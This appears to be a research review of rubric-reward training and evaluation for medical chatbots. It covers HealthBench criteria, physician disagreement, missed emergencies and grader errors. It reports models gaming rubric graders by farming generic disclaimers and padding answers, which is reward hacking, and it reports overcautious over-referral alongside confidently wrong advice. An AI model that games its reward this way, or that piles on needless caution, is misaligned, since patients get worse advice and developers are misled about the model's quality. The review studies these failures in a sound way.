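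Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, argue that critics of checklists often have an outdated kind in mind. Modern checklists can group related behaviours into one item, give more marks to important items and award partial credit. For example, an examiner might give full marks for measuring blood pressure to within 5% and fewer for measuring it to within 10%. They also cite a 2015 review of 45 studies by Ilgen and colleagues, which found the evidence for checklists stronger than many had thought. Newer evidence they cite suggests that checklists can detect growing expertise as well as rating scales do. The finding of Hodges and colleagues is therefore a warning about a particular kind of checklist, not evidence that all checklists fail.

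Homer and colleagues rescored a British final-year examination using simple weights instead of the examiners' own. The change reversed the initial pass-or-fail decision for eight candidates, or 3% of the cohort. If about a tenth of the candidates were borderline, as the researchers assume, those eight make up roughly 30% of the borderline group. The original weights gave slightly better measures of quality.

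Earlier studies found that weighting barely affects pass rates or overall quality. This is less reassuring for training, where a small change in weights can affect which answers GRPO reinforces. Partial credit could help. For example, a generic referral might earn one point and a referral that gives the reason might earn four, instead of both earning four.

### HealthBench's consensus criteria

Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation. The 34 consensus criteria are general, so physicians can use each one to mark answers in many conversations. A criterion that broad can require a referral or an expression of uncertainty, but it can't name the drug or the organ at risk.

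The benchmark partly makes up for this by tagging conversations with categories that physicians agreed on, so that different conversations call for different kinds of caution. These invented examples show the categories for three of its themes:

| Theme and category | Question | Fitting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency referral: emergency | "Dad's face is drooping and he's slurring his words." | Tells the user to call an ambulance now |
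| Emergency referral: conditional | "I banged my head yesterday and it still aches." | Names the signs that would call for emergency care, or asks about them |
| Emergency referral: not an emergency | "My nose has been running for three days." | Gives home care advice and doesn't mention the emergency department |
| Hedging: reducible uncertainty | "How much paracetamol can my daughter have?" | Asks for her age and weight |
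| Hedging: only irreducible uncertainty | "Why did I start getting migraines at 30?" | Explains that doctors often can't identify a cause |
| Hedging: no uncertainty | "Do antibiotics cure colds?" | Says no, without qualification |
| Context seeking: not enough context | "Is my blood test result normal?" | Asks which test it was and what the result was |
| Context seeking: enough context | The same question, with the test, result and normal range | Answers the question |

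In the benchmark, "hedging" is short for responding under uncertainty and doesn't imply that the caution is defensive. Uncertainty is reducible when it comes from a missing fact or an ambiguous question, since more information could remove it, and irreducible when it comes from the limits of medical knowledge.

The same cautious reply to every question would suit only some of these categories. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) notes that sending someone to emergency care unnecessarily and failing to send someone who needs it both count as mistakes. For conditional cases, the benchmark accepts either a question about the missing facts or a description of the likely situations that would require emergency care.

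You et al. found that most physicians agreed on a single emergency category for 453 of the 482 conversations in the theme: 139 emergencies, 180 conditional cases and 134 non-emergencies. A model that sent everyone to the emergency department would match 31% of these. Linzmayer et al. reported 75% for the same policy, but they used a smaller set of cases with clear urgency and their own urgency levels.

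You and colleagues then asked five models to sort the 453 conversations into the three categories. The models almost never labelled a non-emergency as an emergency (at most 6 of the 134 cases), but they put between 30% and 49% of non-emergencies into a more urgent category, usually the conditional one. They also labelled between 21 and 63 of the 180 conditional cases as emergencies. Most of their excess caution with non-emergencies was therefore mild, equivalent to telling a user with a runny nose when to go to hospital. However, the models only chose labels and might have behaved differently when writing full answers.

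### How often physicians disagree

To check its automatic grader, OpenAI also asked physicians to mark models' answers against the consensus criteria. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, which Borgohain and Mariathas used to study where and why physicians disagree. They define a case as one criterion applied to one answer in one conversation, which gives 29,511 cases. The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of their judgements and disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases.

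| Cases | Share disputed |
|---|---|
| All cases | 22.5% |
| Hedging | 19.2% |
| Emergency referrals | 25.8% |
| Context seeking | 30.0% |
| **By type of uncertainty** | |
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only irreducible uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Any reducible uncertainty | 28.0% |
| **By amount of context** | |
| Enough context | 25.8% |
| Not enough context | 35.3% |

Two physicians who each marked criteria as met at random 77% of the time would disagree in about 35% of cases. The observed disagreement rate of 22.5% is only about a third lower. "Consensus" therefore means that physicians agreed on what a good answer should do, which is easier than agreeing on whether a particular answer does it. Developers who reuse the data can miss this distinction. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes the consensus criteria as "deterministic, unambiguous", though it uses its own rubrics as the reward when it uses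 the consensus conversations for reinforcement learning.

Scores on the consensus criteria also vary between implementations. Inspect Evals lists OpenAI's original error rates for three models as 8% to 12%. When it repeated the test on 250 conversations, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the same models had error rates of 19% to 22%. Both the sample and the grader changed, so the grader may not account for the whole difference.

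Borgohain and Mariathas found that individual strictness explains very little of the disagreement among physicians. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the combination of physician, criterion and answer, or on chance. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. They also found no significant difference between any two specialties. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and to split on those in between, although the method produces part of this pattern.

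Physicians were fairly consistent in grading hedging when the facts were complete, but much less so when the conversation lacked a fact or was ambiguous. Disagreement was about twice as common in those conversations as in cases with no uncertainty, and the odds of a dispute were 2.55 times as high. Where medical knowledge itself was uncertain, physicians disagreed no more often than in cases with no uncertainty. Weighted by size, the disagreement rates for the three groups average 19.2%, the same as the figure for hedging as a whole.

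Suppose the man with the sore knee doesn't say whether he takes other medicines, and a chatbot replies, "Tell your pharmacist about anything else you take." Two physicians may both read this reply correctly and still disagree about it. One may decide that it accounts for the missing information, while the other may think the chatbot should have asked him directly.

Missing information explains only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. It may not be the direct cause, because the comparison doesn't hold the criterion constant and conversations with missing facts may require harder judgements, such as whether the model asked the right question. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that test writers could reduce disagreement by filling gaps in their scenarios. That would help where a gap is accidental, but a test of context seeking has to leave some information out.

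### What agreement does not establish

These results suggest that physicians can apply hedging criteria at least as consistently as HealthBench's other consensus criteria, but they are not evidence that the answers meeting those criteria contain useful caution. If a criterion requires only that an answer recommend a professional, two physicians reading the chatbot's stock reply about ibuprofen would agree that the reply meets it. Agreement may even be unusually high on criteria that boilerplate can satisfy, because a plain phrase is easy to recognise.

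The low dispute rate for hedging could also partly reflect how often answers pass. If physicians randomly marked hedging criteria as met 89% of the time, they would disagree in just under 20% of cases, about the same as the observed 19.2%. Borgohain and Mariathas don't report a separate pass rate for hedging, so the gap between hedging and context seeking might be due more to pass rates than to how clear the criteria were.

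The number of graders also limits the results. Exactly two physicians marked 94.1% of the cases, so nearly every dispute lacks a majority to suggest which mark was right. No physician marked the same case twice, so the data can't separate a real difference of opinion from a mark that the same doctor might have changed on another day. Such changes could be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

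### The dispute over expert opinion

Disagreement rates can't reveal a mistake that all the physicians share. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that HealthBench is vulnerable to such mistakes because it relies on expert opinion, which evidence-based medicine ranks below systematic reviews and trials. They warn that its rubrics may turn regional habits and individual doctors' preferences into a standard for everyone. They expect the problem to be worst in low- and middle-income countries, because the benchmark includes little on neglected tropical diseases and its criteria may conflict with local guidelines.

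A panel of physicians from well-served cities could consistently agree that a referral criterion should reward telling a feverish child's family to go to the emergency department. That may be good advice in a city with several hospitals. For a family a day's journey from the nearest one, a good answer might say which signs justify the journey and what a local health worker can do in the meantime.

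Mutisya and colleagues propose linking each criterion to a recorded version of a clinical practice guideline and giving more weight to criteria backed by stronger evidence. They would also let local context override a general rule and use later patient outcomes as feedback. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Mutisya and colleagues did not run an evaluation, so they identify risks but do not measure how much those risks distort HealthBench scores.

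There appears to have been no direct reply from the HealthBench team. The original HealthBench paper, as quoted by Borgohain and Mariathas, calls disagreement "inherent in the exercise" and attributes it partly to differences in risk tolerance and communication style. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that physicians are inconsistent, but it doesn't address whether they may be consistently wrong for some patients.

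Other researchers have made similar criticisms and begun to build alternatives. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for giving no clear reason why one criterion is worth more than another, and generates its own rubrics from guidelines. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) draws on about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, textbooks and similar documents. Each of its medical criteria has a record that includes, where relevant, the source passage, the document's version, the patients it covers and the region.

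This approach could make caution criteria more specific. A guideline on painkillers would explain why ibuprofen is dangerous with ramipril and a diuretic, so a criterion that follows it closely would have to mention the kidneys. The approach would probably do less to reduce disagreement between physicians, because they disagreed most when the conversation lacked information about the patient, and a guideline can't supply that information.

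Guidelines also contain human judgements. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that guidelines are relatively coarse summaries that can hide uncertainty and differences between patients. They want developers to train and test medical models on what happened to real patients after treatment. For a referral, the equivalent evidence would be whether people who received the advice saw a doctor and whether the visit helped.

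## What models learn when medical rubrics pay for disclaimers

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI provide the most detailed evidence on what a model learns from caution criteria. In one of their medical training runs, the model's share of the available points for safety disclaimers rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain for any kind of criterion. Three frontier models then judged the answers without seeing the rubric and rated the trained model's answers as no safer than the original model's.

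### The experiment

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using GRPO on 12,519 medical questions with RubricHub rubrics. The grader was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Its grades on medical criteria matched the majority vote of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in 92.1% of cases. A parallel run with a weaker grader had far more grading errors, so the run with the strong grader shows more clearly what the model learns from the rubrics themselves.

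The panel's three judge models took no part in training. Afterwards, they compared the trained and original models' answers to 500 questions, once with the rubric and once without. Without the rubric, each judge rated both answers from 1 to 7 on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance, safety and overall quality. The judges saw each pair in both orders, in case they favoured whichever answer came first. The same judges made both comparisons, so a difference in judging ability can't explain why the two results disagree.

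### Presence and absence criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues also had a language model sort 12,956 criteria, about 26 per question, by what the grader must check. A presence criterion is met when the answer contains something, such as an explanation of the kidney risk for the man with the sore knee. An absence criterion is met when the answer avoids an error or an unwanted feature, such as a claim that daily ibuprofen is safe for him. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

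HealthBench is less lopsided, with 76.1% presence criteria and 22.5% absence criteria, partly because its physicians wrote criteria with negative points. To compare the two datasets, the researchers counted each negative criterion as met when an answer avoided the fault. The table shows how much of each category the model satisfied before and after training on RubricHub. The first five categories are presence criteria and the last two are absence criteria.

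| What the criterion checks | RubricHub weight | Before | After | HealthBench weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 4.7% | 40.1% | 48.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 12.6% | 32.5% | 43.2% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 31.6% | 32.6% | 41.2% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 45.4% | 56.2% |
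| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 8.6% | 59.1% | 60.3% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 7.8% | 68.5% | 73.2% |
| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | 14.7% | 73.9% | 69.4% |

A presence criterion can be hard to meet. The largest category requires a specific fact, and a model can't explain the kidney risk without knowing about it. The 90.2% therefore doesn't measure how many points boilerplate could earn. The "safety disclaimer" category comes closer to measuring that, although it is broader than its name suggests, because it includes referrals to a professional as well as statements of the model's limits.

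### The gain in disclaimers

Scores on the disclaimer criteria rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for the rubrics as a whole. Disclaimers carried 8.4% of the weight but supplied about 2.9 of those 13.5 points, more than a fifth of the improvement. Specific facts had almost six times the weight but supplied only about twice as much of the gain.

The model never trained on HealthBench, but its disclaimers increased there too, by 10.8 points. This was again the largest gain, just ahead of the 10.7-point rise in listing items. Disclaimers carry more weight in HealthBench, so they account for roughly 30% of the overall rise.

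Disclaimers are probably quick to learn because the same sentence fits almost any question, while a fact about migraines earns points only on questions about migraines. The model also needed no new knowledge to write a referral. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the original model's instructions, its score rose from 0.25 to 0.75 without any training. Some of that gain came from facts in the rubric, but a criterion that asks for a referral adds no new facts. For such criteria, training mainly has to teach the model to include the sentence by default.

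If patients had needed the added caution, the judges without a rubric should have noticed. Their instructions told them to lower the safety rating for missing caveats and to reserve the top rating for answers with appropriate ones. These are their average ratings:

| Rating without a rubric (1–7) | RubricHub, before | After | HealthBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
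| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Safety ratings barely changed on either set of questions. The simplest explanation is that most of the new disclaimers were redundant. But the safety rating also covers dangerous advice, and the trained model made more factual errors, so useful warnings and new mistakes may have offset each other. Rating the trained model's answers again with the disclaimers deleted would help distinguish between these explanations, but Mahmoud and colleagues don't report this test.

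### Better by the rubric, worse without it

The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. Excluding ties, their preference switched in this way on 304 of 432 questions.

Completeness was the only rating that improved on the RubricHub questions. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, and conciseness fell by almost three points on the seven-point scale. Factual correctness fell by 0.85, which corresponds to roughly one more false claim per answer because its scale is tied to the number of false claims.

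The other three main runs used science questions, the weaker grader or both. For these runs, Mahmoud and colleagues report comparisons without a rubric by GPT-5.4 alone, and it also preferred the original model in all three. The trained model did best in the science run with the strong grader, where it won 37.6% of these comparisons.

The reversal was much milder on HealthBench. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the trained model on 68% of questions when they had the physicians' rubrics, and the original model on 57% when they didn't. Answers grew by a factor of 1.7, compared with 2.8 on RubricHub, perhaps because HealthBench's questions prompted shorter replies. HealthBench's more balanced rubrics can't explain the difference, because the model had trained only on RubricHub.

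Part of the reversal may also reflect the instructions for judging without a rubric. Under these instructions, judges had to pay special attention to false claims and rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it puts a model that has learned to write long lists at a disadvantage. Judges with more neutral instructions might have preferred the original model less often.

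### Why the rubrics might cause this

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics specify in detail what an answer should contain but include little guidance on what it should avoid. A rubric writer can list the facts, warnings and referrals that belong in an answer, but would find it much harder to list every way an answer can be bloated, misleading or subtly wrong. As a result, adding a sentence can often earn points and rarely loses any.

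In the ibuprofen case, the rubric might reward the kidney warning, the safer painkiller and the referral. Unless its writer foresaw the problem, the rubric would not penalize surrounding the kidney warning with eight general cautions about side effects, alcohol and allergies. A model that gives all nine warnings would then score at least as well as one that gives only the warning the man needs.

To support this explanation, the researchers compared answers to the same question from eight points in training and checked whether those that satisfied more of the rubric were also longer or less accurate. Meeting disclaimer criteria had a correlation of 0.42 with length and 0.19 with the number of incorrect claims, both the highest of any category. The second correlation is weak and would account for only about 3% of the variation in errors.

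Disclaimers had a correlation of only 0.03 with the error rate, the share of claims that were wrong. Answers with more disclaimers therefore contained more false claims mainly because they made more claims overall. On HealthBench, the correlations were 0.06 with incorrect claims and 0.02 with the error rate.

Hard questions tend to produce both lower rubric scores and more errors. Comparing answers to the same question removes this effect of difficulty, but not the effect of training time. Length, disclaimers and false claims all increased during training, so they would correlate even if none of them affected the others. Mahmoud and colleagues say they have not shown causation.

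A direct test would be to change the rubric's balance and retrain the model, which the researchers propose as a next step. The closest existing evidence counts against the balance as the explanation, because when Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their medical rubrics, the model's HealthBench score stayed the same. But more than three quarters of HealthBench's weight rests on presence criteria, so it is poorly suited to detecting whether pitfall criteria make answers shorter or more accurate. These data also can't rule out the rival explanation that the cause is the way the reward adds up points for separate criteria.

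### How far the result reaches

The disclaimer figures come from a single training run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only to study grader errors. A larger model might earn more of its points from specific facts and rely less on disclaimers, or it might learn the disclaimers faster.

All the judges were also language models. The researchers compared the panel's rubric marks with those of medical experts and found agreement in the range reported between human graders. They don't report a similar check for the ratings without a rubric, on which the reversal depends. In those ratings, each of the three judges preferred the original model on 68% to 73% of questions, but language models can share a bias toward shorter answers.

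Some of the added caution may well have been appropriate. The original model earned only a quarter of the disclaimer points, so it may have been leaving out referrals that patients needed. On RubricHub, the only evidence that patients needed those referrals is the criteria, which another model wrote. On HealthBench, physicians asked for the caution, and the trained model gave it more often than the original did.

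The study also doesn't report how many of the new disclaimers were specific to the case. The experiment shows that a model trained on these rubrics learned to add far more of the caution they rewarded, with no measured gain in safety. This is consistent with disclaimer farming, but to confirm it, someone would have to read the added sentences and check whether they change with the facts of each case.

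### Disclaimers and referrals in deployed chatbots

Studies of commercial chatbots seem to show the opposite. Sharma and colleagues found that statements such as "I am not a doctor" gradually almost disappeared. Their average rate fell from 12.4% for models from 2023 to 7.5% for those from 2024, and by 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 gave no such disclaimers.

Models differed widely around the yearly averages. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash still included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 2.5%. The researchers queried the models through APIs, so they would have missed any permanent notice that a consumer app shows beside the conversation.

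Models continued to refer patients to professionals. In July 2025, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues put 227 real patient questions to four models (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026). Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, either outright or if the symptoms continued or got worse. Grok 3, one of the four, gave an explicit or urgent referral in 89% of its answers. The questions differed between the two studies, but the most likely reason for the contrast is that Sharma and colleagues did not count referrals. Developers seem to have dropped the model's disclaimer about itself but kept the advice to see someone else.

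All four models gave stronger advice in more urgent cases and rarely sent people with minor problems to urgent care, but their advice matched the urgency only loosely. Two raters rated 77 of the questions low urgency, meaning that online advice was enough for the time being, and 40 high urgency. The published counts imply that OpenAI's GPT-4o told at least 52 of the 77 low-urgency patients to see a professional whether or not their symptoms got worse. It gave only 23 urgent referrals, two of them to low-urgency patients, so at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency patients did not get one.

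GPT-4o also classified the answers, and it agreed only moderately with doctors when rating its own, so these counts are approximate. In finished products, Reis and colleagues found almost no relationship between the strength of a referral and the length of the answer, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues saw length and disclaimers grow together during training.

### Missed emergencies

ChatGPT Health's failure to recognise about half of clear emergencies is the best-known evidence that a medical chatbot can give too little warning. According to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, that figure comes from 64 responses to four written cases, which covered only worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. The tool missed the emergency in 33 of those responses, 28 of them about asthma. It missed none in 128 further responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis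 and aortic dissection.

In all 33 errors, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one asthma case, it identified the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of respiratory failure, but did not act on it, citing his ability to speak in full sentences.

Irrelevant facts also affected the tool's caution. One case described a man who had thought about taking a large number of pills. The tool displayed a crisis message in all 16 versions without blood test results but in none of the 16 that added normal results, even though normal results don't make a suicidal patient safer.

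The test also required the tool to rate urgency by choosing one of four letters. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much this mattered by giving the published cases to six other frontier models in several formats. On the same four emergency cases, the models understated the urgency in 17% of answers with the original prompt. The rate was 50% when the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the reworded cases with a single letter.

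Every error in the free answers was a recommendation to see a doctor soon, and many of these answers were more careful than their classification suggests. For a patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The graders had to classify only the main recommendation, so they scored this as a missed emergency. A clinician who reviewed a sample of answers from across the test rated 20 of 23 as safe.

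The results from Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that the 50% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in ordinary use. However, they did not test ChatGPT Health, and their results don't show that its advice was safe. The results may also help explain why the models that Linzmayer and colleagues tested appeared less cautious in conversation than when choosing from a list. Of the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 60% made urgent care depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. That is often good advice, but it is hard to reduce to one level of urgency.

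Newer tests confirm that missed emergencies are a real problem, but their frequency depends heavily on the condition, the model and the format of the test. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were right in 89% of cases overall and generally recognised emergencies. They had more trouble telling patients who needed a routine appointment from those who could stay at home.

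### Confident wrong answers

Chatbots can also leave out caution about their own claims. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five popular chatbots 250 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% rated highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or harm.

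BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) reports that the chatbots gave these answers confidently, with few caveats, and refused to answer only twice. Open-ended questions, the kind that rubrics are meant to grade, produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers. The researchers designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the error rate in normal use is probably lower.

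A generic disclaimer would have done little to help these readers. Someone who asks whether a stem cell clinic can repair a damaged knee needs to know that the evidence for that treatment is poor. "Please consult a healthcare professional" leaves that out, and the professional they consult may work for the clinic.

### Why both findings can be true

Disclaimer farming in a training experiment is consistent with missing warnings in products. The studies looked at different models, and most of the product evidence is too old to show the effects of rubric training. Tiller's team tested chatbots in February 2025, and Sharma and colleagues finished testing in April. OpenAI released HealthBench later that year, and Gunjal and colleagues published Rubrics as Rewards in July. The decline in disclaimers therefore began before training on medical rubrics became common, and has some other cause.

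OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, but this doesn't show that it trained the product on such rubrics. Developers rarely publish what they reward. They can also offset a habit learned from rubrics with other training, or with instructions the user never sees. For example, a model might learn to add disclaimers from medical rubrics and then stop when its developer trains it to sound more direct.

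The studies also measured different things. Mahmoud and colleagues counted referrals and disclaimers together, Sharma and colleagues counted only disclaimers, and the triage studies measured whether the advice matched the urgency of the case. A chatbot could do well on the first measure and badly on the other two. GPT-4o came close to this in the study by Reis and colleagues. It referred most patients with minor complaints but gave no urgent advice to many patients with urgent ones.

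A rubric can reward a disclaimer that misses an emergency. Suppose a woman with asthma has used her inhaler four times without relief, and the rubric gives four points for advising medical attention. "See a doctor in the next day or two" earns all four points, although she may need an emergency department tonight. If every answer in a GRPO group advises medical attention in some form, they all get the same four points, and subtracting the group's average cancels them out. Unless another criterion rewards advising emergency care, training doesn't push the model to change "in the next day or two" to "now".

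## Why graders give points for caution that says nothing

In the asthma example, the grader was right to award the four points, because the rubric required too little. But even when a rubric requires the right thing, boilerplate can earn points if the grader accepts a generic phrase instead.

In another invented example, a stray dog has bitten a woman near her home, and she asks a chatbot whether she needs a rabies vaccine. The answer depends on the country. In India, where stray dogs can carry rabies, she should start the vaccine today. In Britain, where dogs don't carry it, she should worry more about an ordinary infection. She hasn't said where she lives, so the rubric gives eight points for asking. The chatbot tells her that rabies guidelines vary by region and that she should follow local advice. It never asks, but the grader notes that the answer "takes location into account" and marks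 the criterion as met.

### Vacuous Credit

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, named this failure Vacuous Credit. It consists of points that a grader awards for a criterion although the required information or action is missing from the answer. Empty reassurance, general safety advice and defensive qualifications can all earn it. For one answer, the amount is:

**Vacuous Credit = sum of (w × m × e) ÷ maximum points**

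The sum runs over the criteria that require the answer to provide or do something. For each one, *w* is its point value, *m* is 1 if the grader marks it as met, and *e* is 1 if the answer leaves out the required content completely. If the dog-bite rubric offers 20 points, the remark about regions adds 8 × 1 × 1 ÷ 20, or 0.40. When an answer meets only part of a criterion, *e* is 0, so the measure doesn't count undeserved credit for partial answers.

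Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on HealthBench twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. They then had three stronger models mark answers to separate test questions, and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. In both runs, the training reward rose while the stronger models' scores fell. The share of the rubric that the answers fully satisfied fluctuated but declined overall, and Vacuous Credit persisted throughout. Requiring unanimity lowers the scores from the start, but doesn't easily explain why they fell during training. Each run used only one random seed, so a repeat might show a smaller decline or none.

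The researchers tested whether credit depended on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 produce two versions of each, one with only the content that met the criterion removed and, as a control, one with only the generic statements removed. The table shows how many answers in each version the graders still gave credit.

| Grader | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
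|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A perfect grader would have kept 0% of the awards in the first column and 100% in the second. With GPT-4o-mini, deleting the substance of an answer reduced the share of awards kept by only 11 percentage points more than deleting the filler did. GPT-5.4-mini did better, with a gap of 25 points, but it still gave credit to more than two-thirds of the answers that no longer met the criterion.

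These percentages show how little the marks depended on content, but not how common Vacuous Credit is in training, where the model may seldom write answers like the edited ones. Some of the points still awarded after the edits may have been deserved, if GPT-5.5 left traces of the required content. The test covered criteria of all kinds, and the rate for caution criteria alone could well be higher, since a stock warning uses many of the same words as the specific warning a rubric asks for.

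Fan and Yoon blame the wording of criteria as well as the graders. A grader has some excuse for crediting a remark about regions if the criterion is "considers the patient's location," but not if it is "asks for the patient's location." Their training method, also called MetaRubric, is meant to correct both faults.

### How one false award changes training

GRPO compares each answer's score with the others in its group, so points wrongly given to one answer also affect the rest. Suppose the model writes four answers to the woman with the dog bite. The table shows each answer's score and its GRPO result, calculated as in the ibuprofen example.

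| Answer | Asks where she lives? | Correct score | GRPO result | Score with false award | GRPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.50 | +0.45 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| B | No, but says guidelines vary by region | 0.30 | −1.34 | 0.70 | +1.34 |
| C | Yes | 0.60 | +1.34 | 0.60 | +0.45 |
| D | No | 0.40 | −0.45 | 0.40 | −1.34 |

With correct marks, the average is 0.45, and training makes A and C, which both ask the question, more likely. The false award raises B's score to 0.70 and the average to 0.55. B, the worst of the four answers, now gets the strongest reinforcement. A's score hasn't changed, but it is now below the average, so training makes A less likely even though it asked the right question.

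Fan and Yoon report that correcting a single award can reverse an answer's result in this way, but they don't report how often this happens. Random mistakes probably do limited harm, because they push in different directions from one group to the next. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments on programming tasks in which random errors in up to 20% of rewards lowered performance by only about one point.

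A grader that always accepts the remark about regions is more dangerous, because the model can learn that mentioning regions is enough to meet the criterion. This happens when some answers in a group neither ask the question nor mention regions. If every answer does at least one of these, the criterion has no effect on training, as in the asthma example.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a model's apparent progress consists of false awards. In addition to the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, their strong grader, they did one with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and kept all other settings the same. Every 25 training steps, they had the model answer 300 test questions and picked out the criteria that the grader marked as met for the first time since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new points that a panel of three frontier models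 unanimously rejects:

**exploitation rate = sum of (w × N × J) ÷ sum of (w × N)**

Here *w* is the criterion's weight. *N* is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met now but did not at the previous check, and *J* is 1 if all three panel models mark it as unmet. If the model gains 40 new points and the panel rejects 26 of them, the rate is 65%.

In medicine, the rate rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. In science, it rose from 63% to 75% with the weak grader and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one. In repeats of the weak-grader medical run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

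The 65% rate covers only new points, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the model's total score was false. Some new points would be falsely awarded even if the model had learned nothing, because its answers vary by chance and the grader makes mistakes. But chance is unlikely to explain a 26-point rise that did not occur with the strong grader.

The difference also showed on HealthBench, where the untrained model scored 0.214. Training with the weak grader raised the score to a peak of 0.293 after 200 steps, but it slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The decline was not visible in the weak grader's own reward, which kept rising until near the end of training.

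Testing a grader before training can understate this danger. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria, as judged by the panel's majority vote, and the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited 4.8%. In science, the figures were 19.8% and 5.5%. But across the training runs, the weak grader gave about seven times as many false awards as the strong one. The counts before and during training follow slightly different rules, but the gap probably widened because the model learned to write what the weak grader wrongly accepted.

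### Three families of grading error

To see how the graders went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 false awards in one sentence, and a second model sorted the explanations into three categories. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer never stated. In 29.4%, it matched the answer to the criterion too loosely. Each category has two types, applied here to invented caution criteria.

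| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly earns the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only part of the criterion met** | | | |
| One requirement missing | 32.9% | Tells the man to avoid ibuprofen and suggests a safer painkiller | "It's best to avoid ibuprofen." |
| Too few items | 3.1% | Names three danger signs after a head injury | "Watch for warning signs such as vomiting." |
| **Unstated content credited** | | | |
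| Claim inferred | 17.9% | States that the woman may need a rabies vaccine today | "Dog bites can be serious, so don't ignore this." |
| Reason missing | 16.6% | Advises urgent care for the asthma attack and says why | "Go to the emergency department now." |
| **Match too loose** | | | |
| Related idea accepted | 8.3% | Asks which medicines the man takes | "Do you have any allergies?" |
| Only the topic matches | 21.1% | Asks where the woman lives | "Rabies guidelines vary by region." |

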